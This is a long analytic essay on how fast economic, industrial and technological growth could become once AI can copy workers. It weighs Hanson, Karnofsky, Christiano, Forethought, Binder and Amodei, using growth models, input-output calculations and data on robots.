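The case for monthly doubling rests partly on history. According to Hutter, Hanson points out that the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, sixty times faster than the farming economy did, and argues that another such jump could come. But going from 15 years to one month would be a 180-fold jump, so the Industrial Revolution alone is weak support for monthly doubling. A review on Econlib (2016) assumed for the sake of argument that emulations would work and still found Hanson's reasoning not rigorous enough.

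Holden Karnofsky uses a simpler thought experiment in *The Duplicator*, an essay named after a machine in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. The machine instantly copies people, with all their memories and skills. Karnofsky assumes that the number of copies is unlimited but that each costs something to make.

He argues that for most of history, people's ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. The Duplicator would restore it, because people could turn extra output into extra workers immediately instead of spending decades raising them.

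In Karnofsky's example, 100 people each produce one unit of goods. Every ten units are enough to make one new copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5%. The next year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units in total, which is enough for 11.55 more copies. The population grows by 10% in the first year and 10.5% in the second. Without new ideas, it would still grow exponentially, but at a constant 10% a year.

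Karnofsky suggests that the economy could double every year or every month until it ran short of something like energy or space. He acknowledges that this requires the number of people to grow faster than ideas become harder to find. He also notes that economists still disagree about whether growth accelerated over the past 5,000 years, as his loop implies.

Hanson and Karnofsky both imagine copies of human workers who can do whatever the originals could. Their conclusions apply less well to an AI model that can do only nine-tenths of a job. If people have to do the remaining tenth, the number of people still limits how much work gets done.

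### Who runs the copies

A company can run copies of a model for its own use, rent them to customers, or publish the model's parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. These options have different effects, even if the number of copies is the same.

Copies that work inside an AI company can speed up its research without the public noticing. Suppose a company has enough chips for a million copies, rents out 900,000 and uses 100,000 for research. If it moves 200,000 copies from customers to research, its research workforce triples although the total AI population hasn't grown. So the number of copies working inside the company can grow quickly even if customers adopt AI slowly.

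Wide use by customers brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and it changes work across many industries. The pace depends partly on how fast customers can reorganise around AI. The developer keeps considerable control, since it can monitor what the copies do, raise the price or withdraw the model.

A developer that releases an open-weight model gives up most of that control. It can't limit the number of copies or recall them, and many companies can sell access to the same model. Competition between these companies pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. This helps the model spread but leaves its developer with less money for the next one.

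Forethought considers it an open question whether superintelligent help would be widely available, perhaps through open weights, or limited to company leaders and a few other influential people. It warns that a small group with exclusive access could become hard to hold accountable.

### One project or the whole economy

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself from obscurity to overwhelming power within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together. He thought the whole AI industry might grow very quickly, but no project would gain a large lead.

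Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team invented the computer mouse and demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools, much like an AI that improves itself. The team foresaw modern computing well, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and others developed its ideas. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

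He had made a related argument in a 2006 mailing-list discussion, *Two draft papers*. People can share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with one another, yet most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people. An isolated AI would therefore need an *enormous* advantage in sharing knowledge internally to outpace everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that AI systems would find it hard to share what they learned. Two systems might each form a concept of an apple, but their thoughts would be "written in a different language". Improvements to one system would therefore stay in that system and build on one another. Hanson expected the opposite, because technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and later converge on common standards.

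Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, argued that cheap copying could help one project pull ahead. Once a project could run a copy of its best engineer for less than an engineer's wage, it would no longer need to hire outsiders or work with competitors. A government could give the project much of the country's computing power, letting it run millions of copies at once. These copies would start with the same aims, so they might cooperate better than the members of any human organisation.

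Hanson doubted that the copies would stay loyal, since twins fight and ideological movements split into factions, and he expected information to leak between projects. Still, Shulman's argument shows that power doesn't have to be widely distributed, even if there are a huge number of copies.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* later compared their predictions with what had happened. Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before brain emulations. Hanson did better on sharing and on the importance of computing power. Developers converged on neural networks, mostly using a design called the transformer, so an improvement to one system often helped others. And one project can't easily multiply its computing power overnight.

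This record favours Hanson's account of how AI develops while people do most of the research and publish many of their results. It doesn't show what would happen if one company's AI systems did the research and the company kept the results secret.

Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that change is likely to be gradual. It's usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build slightly less powerful AI before the most powerful kind. That AI would already be useful enough to transform the economy. By the time the most powerful systems arrived, weaker ones would have spread widely and growth would already be very fast.

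Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", which he defines as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth in world output in modern history. The research group AI Impacts checked whether past growth had followed the same pattern, in which output doubles over some period only after doubling over a period four times as long. It found exceptions only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. This provides some support for gradual acceleration, but AI could be another exception.

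*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes Yudkowsky's forecast that growth will stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, economic statistics would give no warning, whereas in Christiano's account they would change dramatically beforehand.

Gradual change could still happen within a few years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs to 100%, weighted by economic value. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The essay compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

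### Do copies repeat one another's work?

A million copies of an AI may make much less than a million times the progress of one copy. If they all have the same training and receive the same problem, they may try the same solutions and overlook the same mistakes. Duplicated effort could then slow AI research more than it slows human research.

In the debate, Yudkowsky raised the broader objection that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a century, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He also argued that four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person, even though a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's.

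Extra workers can be a poor substitute for greater ability. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. Kasparov won, even though his opponents had time to analyse the game and four world-class players suggested moves to them. Forethought uses the game to argue that greater ability can be worth a vast number of extra workers.

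However, copies don't have to stay identical. Karnofsky imagines copies of the biochemist Jennifer Doudna who specialise in physics, chemistry and computer science and then work together. Shulman suggested that an em could spend the equivalent of many years studying a subject at high speed, then split into copies that each applied what it had learned to a different problem. An owner could also keep a shared record of failed attempts so that copies didn't repeat them.

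Running fewer but faster copies partly answers Yudkowsky's point about time, but it doesn't help when the work has to wait for a slow experiment or when a problem is beyond the model's ability however long it thinks.

Adding many researchers would speed up progress substantially even if crowding were severe. With 100 times as many researchers, progress would be ten times as fast if the crowding exponent λ is 0.5, and about six times as fast if it is 0.4. These values describe human research, and nobody knows whether λ would be higher or lower for copies of a single AI.

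Crowding matters much less for routine work. Two bookkeepers with identical training don't repeat each other's work if they keep the accounts of different companies.

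## Robots and factories that build more of themselves

Copies of an AI model can take over office work as fast as the chips to run them arrive, but they need machinery to lay bricks or smelt steel. In an industrial explosion, robots and factories would build more robots and factories, so their numbers would grow like a population even if no machine got any better.

Machines don't multiply like this today because they need people. A workshop with ten machinists gains a lot from its tenth lathe and very little from its fifteenth. Economists often describe an economy's output with a formula such as K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is machinery and buildings and L is labour. Doubling K alone raises output by only 32% but doubles the cost of replacing worn-out machines, so investment eventually only replaces what wears out. Doubling both K and L doubles output. If robots can do all the labour, factories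 can produce L as well as K, and these diminishing returns disappear until energy or raw materials run short.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses the same point in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) to explain why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. There is little reason to build more factories when nobody is available to staff them.

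### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, expects three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Phones or other sensors let an AI watch what each person is doing, advise them on the next step and coordinate large teams. This needs no new robots, so it could start early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it would raise physical output about tenfold, from three gains:

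- **Better workers, about 2×.** The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- **Better-run firms, about 3×.** Top firms are about three times as productive as the average.
- **More manual workers, about 2×.** People who lose office jobs to AI move into physical work.

Tenfold looks too high. The first two gains overlap, since top firms are productive partly because they employ better workers. The third ignores diminishing returns. With the formula above, doubling the number of workers without adding machines multiplies output by only about 1.5. Binder also estimates a far smaller gain from better management. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he reports that an American plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant, and he assumes that AI could close only about a third of that gap.

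In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of factories makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until together they can reproduce the whole network, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long one doubling would take with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to run it.

They first compare the value of factories' output with the value of their capital. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would take about two years to produce equipment worth as much as that capital. Better control by AI might shorten this to a year or less. They then estimate how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that works three times the hours of a $40,000-a-year labourer, twice as productively, does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs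 $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. The need to build new factories raises the doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human designers and managers bring it back to about one year. Their final estimate is less precise, at a few years rather than months or decades.

Doublings would then get faster as robots got cheaper. Based on records from other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. After 12 doublings and about five and a half years, there are 4,096 times as many robots, and the next doubling takes three weeks. But engineers in those other industries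 had years to learn from each doubling, and learning may not keep pace when they have only weeks.

The third stage, very small-scale manufacturing or nanotechnology, is the most speculative. Small things are quicker to build, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and can absorb materials faster. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for machines. The animals prove that something with a brain can multiply that fast. However, flies make only more flies, and they do it with food that other organisms have produced. These machines would have to supply refined metals, computer chips and power lines.

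### How fast could today's industries copy themselves?

Forethought's figure of about a year relies on averages for all of manufacturing, much of which makes food, medicine and paper. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) works through the economy industry by industry, using input-output tables. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s to record what every industry buys from every other. The calculation has four steps:

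1. For each of 398 American industries, find how much of every other industry's product it uses up per dollar of output. The data are from 2017.
2. Add the buildings and equipment it needs per dollar of yearly output, and the rate at which they wear out.
3. Replace its workers with robots and computing power, which the economy must now also produce.
4. Assume that the economy reinvests everything, and find the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate without any of them running short.

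The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest such rate. If x is the list of each industry's output and g is the growth rate, the condition is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Table A lists the materials that industries use up, table D lists the replacements for worn-out equipment, and table B lists the equipment that each unit of output requires. Output therefore has to cover materials, replacements and expansion.

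An imaginary economy with two industries shows how this works. It has 125 machines, each with a robot to operate it.

| | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines at work | 75 | 50 |
| Yearly output | 50 tonnes | 100 machines |
| Materials used each year | 10 tonnes | 40 tonnes |

Together, the two industries use all 50 tonnes that the first one produces. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 12.5 of the 100 new machines replace old ones and 87.5 add to the stock. The stock grows at a rate of 87.5 / 125, or 70% a year. If every new machine starts work at once, growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in ln 2 / 0.7 years, or about one year.

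The mix of industries also affects how fast the economy grows. If 100 machines produced materials and only 25 built machines, the economy would turn out 50 new machines a year and grow at just 30%, while unused materials piled up. The American economy's mix is also far from the one that would grow fastest. Construction and machinery make up about 6% of its output, compared with about 37% in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

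His results, converted here into doubling times in years, depend on how many hours factories run and on what the calculation includes. Each row adds a complication to the row above.

| What the calculation includes | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock work, with maintenance stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
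| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Replacing human labour is surprisingly cheap. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in 2.1 years at today's operating hours. But plausible estimates of the computing needed span a factor of 10,000, so computing could cost more than ten times what Binder assumes.

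He also assumes that equipment wears out at the same rate however heavily it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth with round-the-clock operation would be about 2.5 percentage points a year slower, which hardly changes the result.

Consumption makes the largest difference. The estimate of doubling in roughly a year assumes that the economy reinvests everything it can, but people might prefer to consume more of the output. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high. For example, if two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 80% a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

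These rates also apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of Binder's series instead starts from the present American economy and measures its size by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. With a half-year construction delay and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

Growth could be faster if factories changed their methods to suit cheap robots. They could do without offices, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and bring back older techniques that use more labour and less machinery. Binder calculates that if labour were free, the American economy of 1947 could copy itself more than twice as fast as today's, because manufacturers have since spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines. He estimates that such changes would give a doubling time of four to eight months without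 any new inventions.

### Delays, energy and raw materials

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction, and this matters more the faster everything else grows. Binder uses a simple one-industry model in which κ is the growth rate without delays and τ is the delay in years:

g = κ e^(−gτ)

If κ is 0.7, the economy doubles in 12 months with no delay, about 16 months with a half-year delay and 24 months with a two-year delay. If κ were twice as high, the economy would double in six months with no delay, but would still take 16 months with a two-year delay.

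Builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. Permits can add much more. In his faster estimates, Binder assumes that AI eliminates permitting time, and he excludes order backlogs for equipment such as turbines and transformers. He accepts that regulation would slow an industrial explosion but doubts that it could prevent one, since factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them. This is a better reason to doubt that regulation could stop an explosion permanently than to doubt that it could delay one by several years.

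Energy is a harder physical limit. Binder estimates that building an economy five times the present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels of oil, and only about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. At projected 2030 costs and with round-the-clock work, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. That calculation includes only four hours of storage. Binder agreed with a reader that this is far too little for a reliable supply, so the actual doubling time with solar power would be longer.

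Metals matter less in his model because mining is a small part of the economy. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment per tonne, the doubling time would rise by only about two weeks. Copper could still become a problem. Binder's appendix on minerals reports that typical ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% now. An economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment, though.

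In the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar point out that resource shortages have never capped economic growth. But the economy took decades to double, which gave people time to find substitutes and improve mining. If it doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in less than three and a half years.

Another reader thought that advanced chip factories might be the main bottleneck, since they are extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that he hadn't studied them in detail and that a broader industry category could be hiding the problem. Input-output tables generally have this weakness because they record the average cost of a product, so they can miss one component that only a few factories can make.

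Some jobs might also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This would work only if those workers could learn the remaining task.

All these calculations start from the assumption that AI can do nearly all the work of producing goods. A user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Its likelihood depends heavily on what robots can do.

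### Robots in 2026

About 5 million industrial robots were working in factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. At 9% a year, the number would double in about eight years, much slower than the annual doubling in the models. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029.

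Shipments of humanoid robots are growing faster from a very small base, though counts differ widely. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints a press release from the federation, puts sales of full-size humanoids at about 7,000 in 2025. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites the market analysts Counterpoint Research for more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including 16,000 in the third quarter. That leaves about 22,000 for the first half. But *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry body that counted over 40,000 from China alone in those six months. Different definitions of a humanoid may explain the gap, so the 2025 and 2026 figures can't give a reliable growth rate.

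Most of these robots do little to replace factory labour. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026. According to the federation's release, most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often depend on a remote human operator. A remote-controlled robot still needs a worker, so labour still limits production. The release also lists other obstacles, including the need for common safety rules, expensive training and upkeep, and the difficulty of making humanoids profitable in industry.

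Binder argues that robots mainly lack good control, which advanced AI would supply. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These examples make it plausible that better AI would make existing hardware much more useful, but maintaining a steel mill is much harder than folding laundry.

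Manufacturers would also have to make far more robots. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that they could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. Counterpoint's figures for 2026 imply about 50,000 a year, so reaching even 5 million would require production to double roughly every seven months. As long as people do most of the work in the robot factories, higher output will depend on human labour. In August 2026, Chinese manufacturers were still testing humanoids on trial factory lines.

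## Technology explosion: rapid advance across many fields

A technology explosion would bring new inventions in medicine, energy, materials and many other fields within the same few years. This differs from the effect of factories that copy themselves, which would give people far more of what they already know how to make. The usual benchmark for a technology explosion is a century of progress in a decade, or ten times the normal pace.

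MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought imagine the last century replayed from 1925 at ten times its real speed to show what that pace would feel like. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Because human thought wouldn't speed up along with technology, they also imagine the century taking its usual hundred years, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

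### How much research effort it would take

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from Jones's idea production function. Dividing both sides by A turns it into an equation for the growth rate of technology:

(dA/dt) / A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

Here A is total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Forethought uses a crowding exponent λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, and assumes that research effort L normally grows by 4% a year. Technology grows steadily when the growth of L^λ exactly offsets the growth of A^β, which gives:

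g_A = λ × g_L / β = 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year

A hundred years at 1.25% makes an economy about 3.5 times as productive. Doing the same in ten years takes growth of 12.5% a year. The research effort needed for that follows in three steps:

1. The pace has to rise tenfold. Because of crowding, that takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much research effort.
2. The pace then has to stay there. Researchers now use up the easy ideas ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, 1.4^10 is about 29.
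3. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a rise of about 620-fold.

That averages 90% a year. But no workforce jumps 21.5-fold all at once, and one that grows steadily has to end up larger to make up for its slow start. Forethought puts the steady rate at around 100% a year, or one doubling. The exact rate depends on the starting point. If the decade begins when AI has just matched all human researchers, so total effort is already twice the human level, effort has to grow 103% a year and rises about 1,200-fold. If the decade begins with human effort alone, the rate is about 120%.

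The value of λ matters more than these details, and it's hard to measure. With λ at 0.5, the three-step calculation gives 2,900-fold, and with no crowding it gives 290-fold. Forethought cites work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of what looks like crowding arose because research took in people with less talent for it as it expanded. Copies of an AI wouldn't get worse as their number grew, so λ might be closer to 1 for them, unless their identical training led them to duplicate one another's work more than people do.

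### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Forethought bases its values for λ and β on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. If the number of researchers rises while growth stays the same, each researcher must be contributing less.

Their best-known example is the computer chip. For decades, engineers doubled the density of chips about every two years. By the time of the study, this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor. Citing the same work, Forethought says that research effort across the whole economy rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

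The two declines look alike, but chips became several million times as dense while the economy's technology improved only about threefold. For the same amount of improvement, ideas got harder to find far more slowly in chips. If we ignore crowding, β is about 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the economy. (Forethought's figure for the economy is 2.4 because it attributes part of the decline to crowding.) With a β that high, the returns parameter r for technology in general is only about 0.3, so progress can't keep accelerating unless something other than better technology keeps supplying more research effort.

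These estimates also come from a 20-fold rise in effort over ninety years, and Forethought applies them to a rise of a thousandfold or more over ten years. The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than it did in the past. The table shows the effect of a higher β, with λ and today's pace unchanged. It starts when AI has just matched human researchers, and the last column counts years of progress at today's pace.

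| β | Yearly growth in effort needed for a century in a decade | Total rise in effort | Years of progress if effort grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.0-fold | 1,200-fold | 300 |
| 3.6 | 2.4-fold | 7,200-fold | 210 |
| 4.8 | 2.9-fold | 48,000-fold | 160 |
| 7.2 | 4.3-fold | 2.3 million-fold | 110 |

Doubling β multiplies the total research effort needed by 40, but yearly growth in effort only has to rise from 2.0-fold to 2.9-fold to supply it. If effort grew fivefold a year, β would have to more than triple before a decade yielded less than a century's worth of progress.

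Changing the form of the equation reduces the estimate more. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, Forethought tries a version in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Even if ideas never get harder to find, a ten-million-fold rise in effort then lifts growth only from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. If effort grows steadily over a decade, technology reaches that rate, 13 times the old one, only at the end. The average pace is about seven times the old one, so the decade delivers 70 years of progress. It would deliver fewer if ideas also got harder to find. The weakest step in Forethought's mathematics is therefore its assumption that a formula fitted to a 20-fold rise in effort still holds for a ten-million-fold one.

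### Why the argument doesn't need self-improving AI

The fivefold growth in the table comes from Forethought's conservative scenario, in which AI matches human researchers just as power shortages stop training runs from getting any larger, and no software feedback loop follows. Each year, the computing power for running AI doubles and better algorithms get 2.5 times as much out of it, so research effort grows fivefold. This is well below the 25-fold growth in the AI population that Forethought derived from 2025 trends. Over a decade, effort still rises about ten-million-fold, which Forethought calculates would bring slightly more than 300 years of progress.

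This scenario does not require AI to improve AI. Human engineers could write better algorithms and design chips at about the speed they do now. The AI systems could stay as clever as they were at the start, as long as there were more of them and they worked on science. In Jones's account of long-run growth, too, it is enough for machines to replace people in producing ideas.

A proliferative explosion could come close to causing a technology explosion by itself, even without better algorithms. If software stopped improving and computing power alone doubled every year, effort would still rise about a thousandfold in a decade, and the same equation gives 97 years of progress.

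The conservative scenario makes one assumption that seems less than conservative. A lack of power stops training runs from growing, yet the computing power for running AI still grows a thousandfold. Developers can spread that work over many sites more easily than training, but a thousandfold rise would still need an enormous amount of electricity. If this computing power grew by only 35% a year, about as fast as chips were getting cheaper, and algorithms improved as much as in the scenario, the model would still give around 210 years. To keep the result below a century, growth in computing power and progress in algorithms would both have to slow a great deal.

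All of these figures are based on AI that can do almost all the thinking that research requires, and AI might never match human researchers. In 2025, Forethought considered such AI fairly likely within a decade or two, but acknowledged that results on tests with clear questions and quick answers are weak evidence of how well AI can choose a research direction or handle experiments that take days.

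### Experiments, equipment and trials

So far the calculation has treated research as pure thought. Forethought corrects for this by splitting research effort into thinking, C, and physical inputs such as laboratories and technicians' work, P:

L = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 comes from American data in which labour accounts for about 70% of the cost of research and development. If P doesn't grow at all, thinking has to jump 80-fold at first instead of 21.5-fold, then grow by 57% a year instead of 40%, for a total increase of about 7,400-fold. Forethought rounds this up to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

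This formula favors high estimates of AI's effect because it assumes that more thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If thinking increases ten-million-fold, the formula gives an 80,000-fold rise in research effort, even with no more microscopes or test animals. That is hard to believe of any experimental science. Economists' "weak-link" models drop this assumption and give much lower growth.

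Forethought also gives practical reasons to expect that a lack of experiments would slow research less than it seems. AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. They could search old data for what people missed, and replace some experiments with simulations, for example in materials science and robotics. Laboratories would become so valuable that money and workers would move into them, and robots could later run them.

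AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a good precedent for calculation replacing many experiments. It has predicted more than 200 million shapes, and Forethought estimates that experimenters would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to match one year of its output. But AlphaFold had plenty of good data to learn from, because experimenters had already spent decades working out protein shapes. Its predictions also leave out details that matter for drug design, which experiments still reveal.

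Forethought's other reply is that overall progress is an average, so medicine and particle physics could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and computational biology might still supply a century's worth. This reply is weak, partly because, as Forethought's own notes point out, a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy. Farming improved enormously and now makes up less than 1% of American output. A century of new mathematics might likewise barely raise total factor productivity, which is how the calculation measures progress. Progress in only a few fields would also be narrower than the rapid advance across many fields that the term "technology explosion" suggests.

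Fields would speed up unevenly because AI could shorten a larger share of the work in some than in others. Suppose a drug takes four years of thinking and laboratory design and six years of trials. If AI makes the first part 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over six years, so it finishes only 1.7 times as fast. If a mathematician spends 99% of a project thinking and 1% waiting for other people, the same AI would make that project 50 times as fast.

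Some delays in medicine come from rules. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because regulators must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Governments could shorten delays like this, but researchers testing whether a drug prevents cancer from returning would still have to wait long enough to see whether it does.

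### Where more intelligence helps

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful about medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and repeats the definition unchanged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026).

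Amodei asks what such a country would run short of. An air force that has no spare planes gains little from more pilots, and he thinks we should ask in the same way how much a task gains from more intelligence. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence, and lists five things that can hold it down:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
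- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and ethics limit what anyone may do, especially to human subjects.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit reliably on a chip.

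He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by replacing animal tests with tests in a dish. He guesses that biology and medicine will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

Amodei bases his guess on a small number of major discoveries. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or a better microscope, and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks more talent could make them ten times as frequent. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another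 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. And since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could pursue them at once.

This is a reasonable case for more discoveries, though hindsight makes it look stronger. It's easy to see now which bacterial oddity deserved attention, and the scientists who make several discoveries may also have the best-equipped laboratories. The weakest step is assuming that ten times as many discoveries would bring ten times as much progress. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old speed. If the two halves add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast and makes 55 years of progress in ten. But if each advance needs some of both, one after the other, it moves only 1.8 times as fast and makes 18 years of progress in ten. Amodei assumes that nearly everything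 else follows from the big discoveries, which may be true of new laboratory tools but is less obviously true of treatments.

Amodei thinks that clinical trials could realistically take about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well, and regulators approved the first mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. Trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. A larger effect wouldn't help with finding rare side effects, which takes many patients however well the drug works. It also wouldn't do much to speed up trials of drugs against ageing, which takes decades, unless researchers find early signs in the body that reliably show whether a treatment is slowing it.

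### How much of science AI would have to automate

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky uses the term PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that would do everything science and technology now need people for. PASTA could be one system or a collection. Some systems might write papers or design experiments, others might judge whether the results are original and correct, and "manager" systems might divide up the work.

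PASTA would restart the loop from Karnofsky's Duplicator, with AI systems in place of copied people. More ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would have more ideas. PASTA might also redesign itself and set off an intelligence explosion. But Karnofsky argues that progress could become explosive even without one, as long as the systems were as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more AI systems.

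He identified the argument's weakest point himself, in *Weak point in "most important century"*. The argument works if AI can do everything that research requires, but AI may be able to do only 99% of it, and the remaining 1% could hold back the rest. For example, AI might design experiments that it can't run, or run them and then have to wait for a regulator's permission.

How much the 1% that AI can't do limits the speedup depends on what the 1% measures. If it is 1% of researchers' work, and the people AI replaces can move to it, research could still go up to 100 times as fast, which is more than enough for a century of progress in a decade. If it is 1% of the tasks but most of the waiting time, as with drug trials, the pace of research might not even double. Karnofsky acknowledges that he hasn't shown in detail how AI could get past such delays.

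He replies that AI wouldn't have to automate all of science. It might be enough to automate research on computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and space probes, since these would provide ever more energy, materials and computing power. That makes his conclusion easier to defend but also changes it, because rapid progress in four kinds of machine would be closer to an industrial explosion than to a technology explosion. A patient waiting for a new drug might not notice much difference for years.

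## The case that progress will stay gradual

Many people who expect gradual change agree that AI is improving quickly but doubt that these improvements will lead just as quickly to useful work, new inventions or still better AI. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) splits the opposite view into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will then rapidly transform the world. A sceptic can accept the first claim, or even the first two, and still reject the last.

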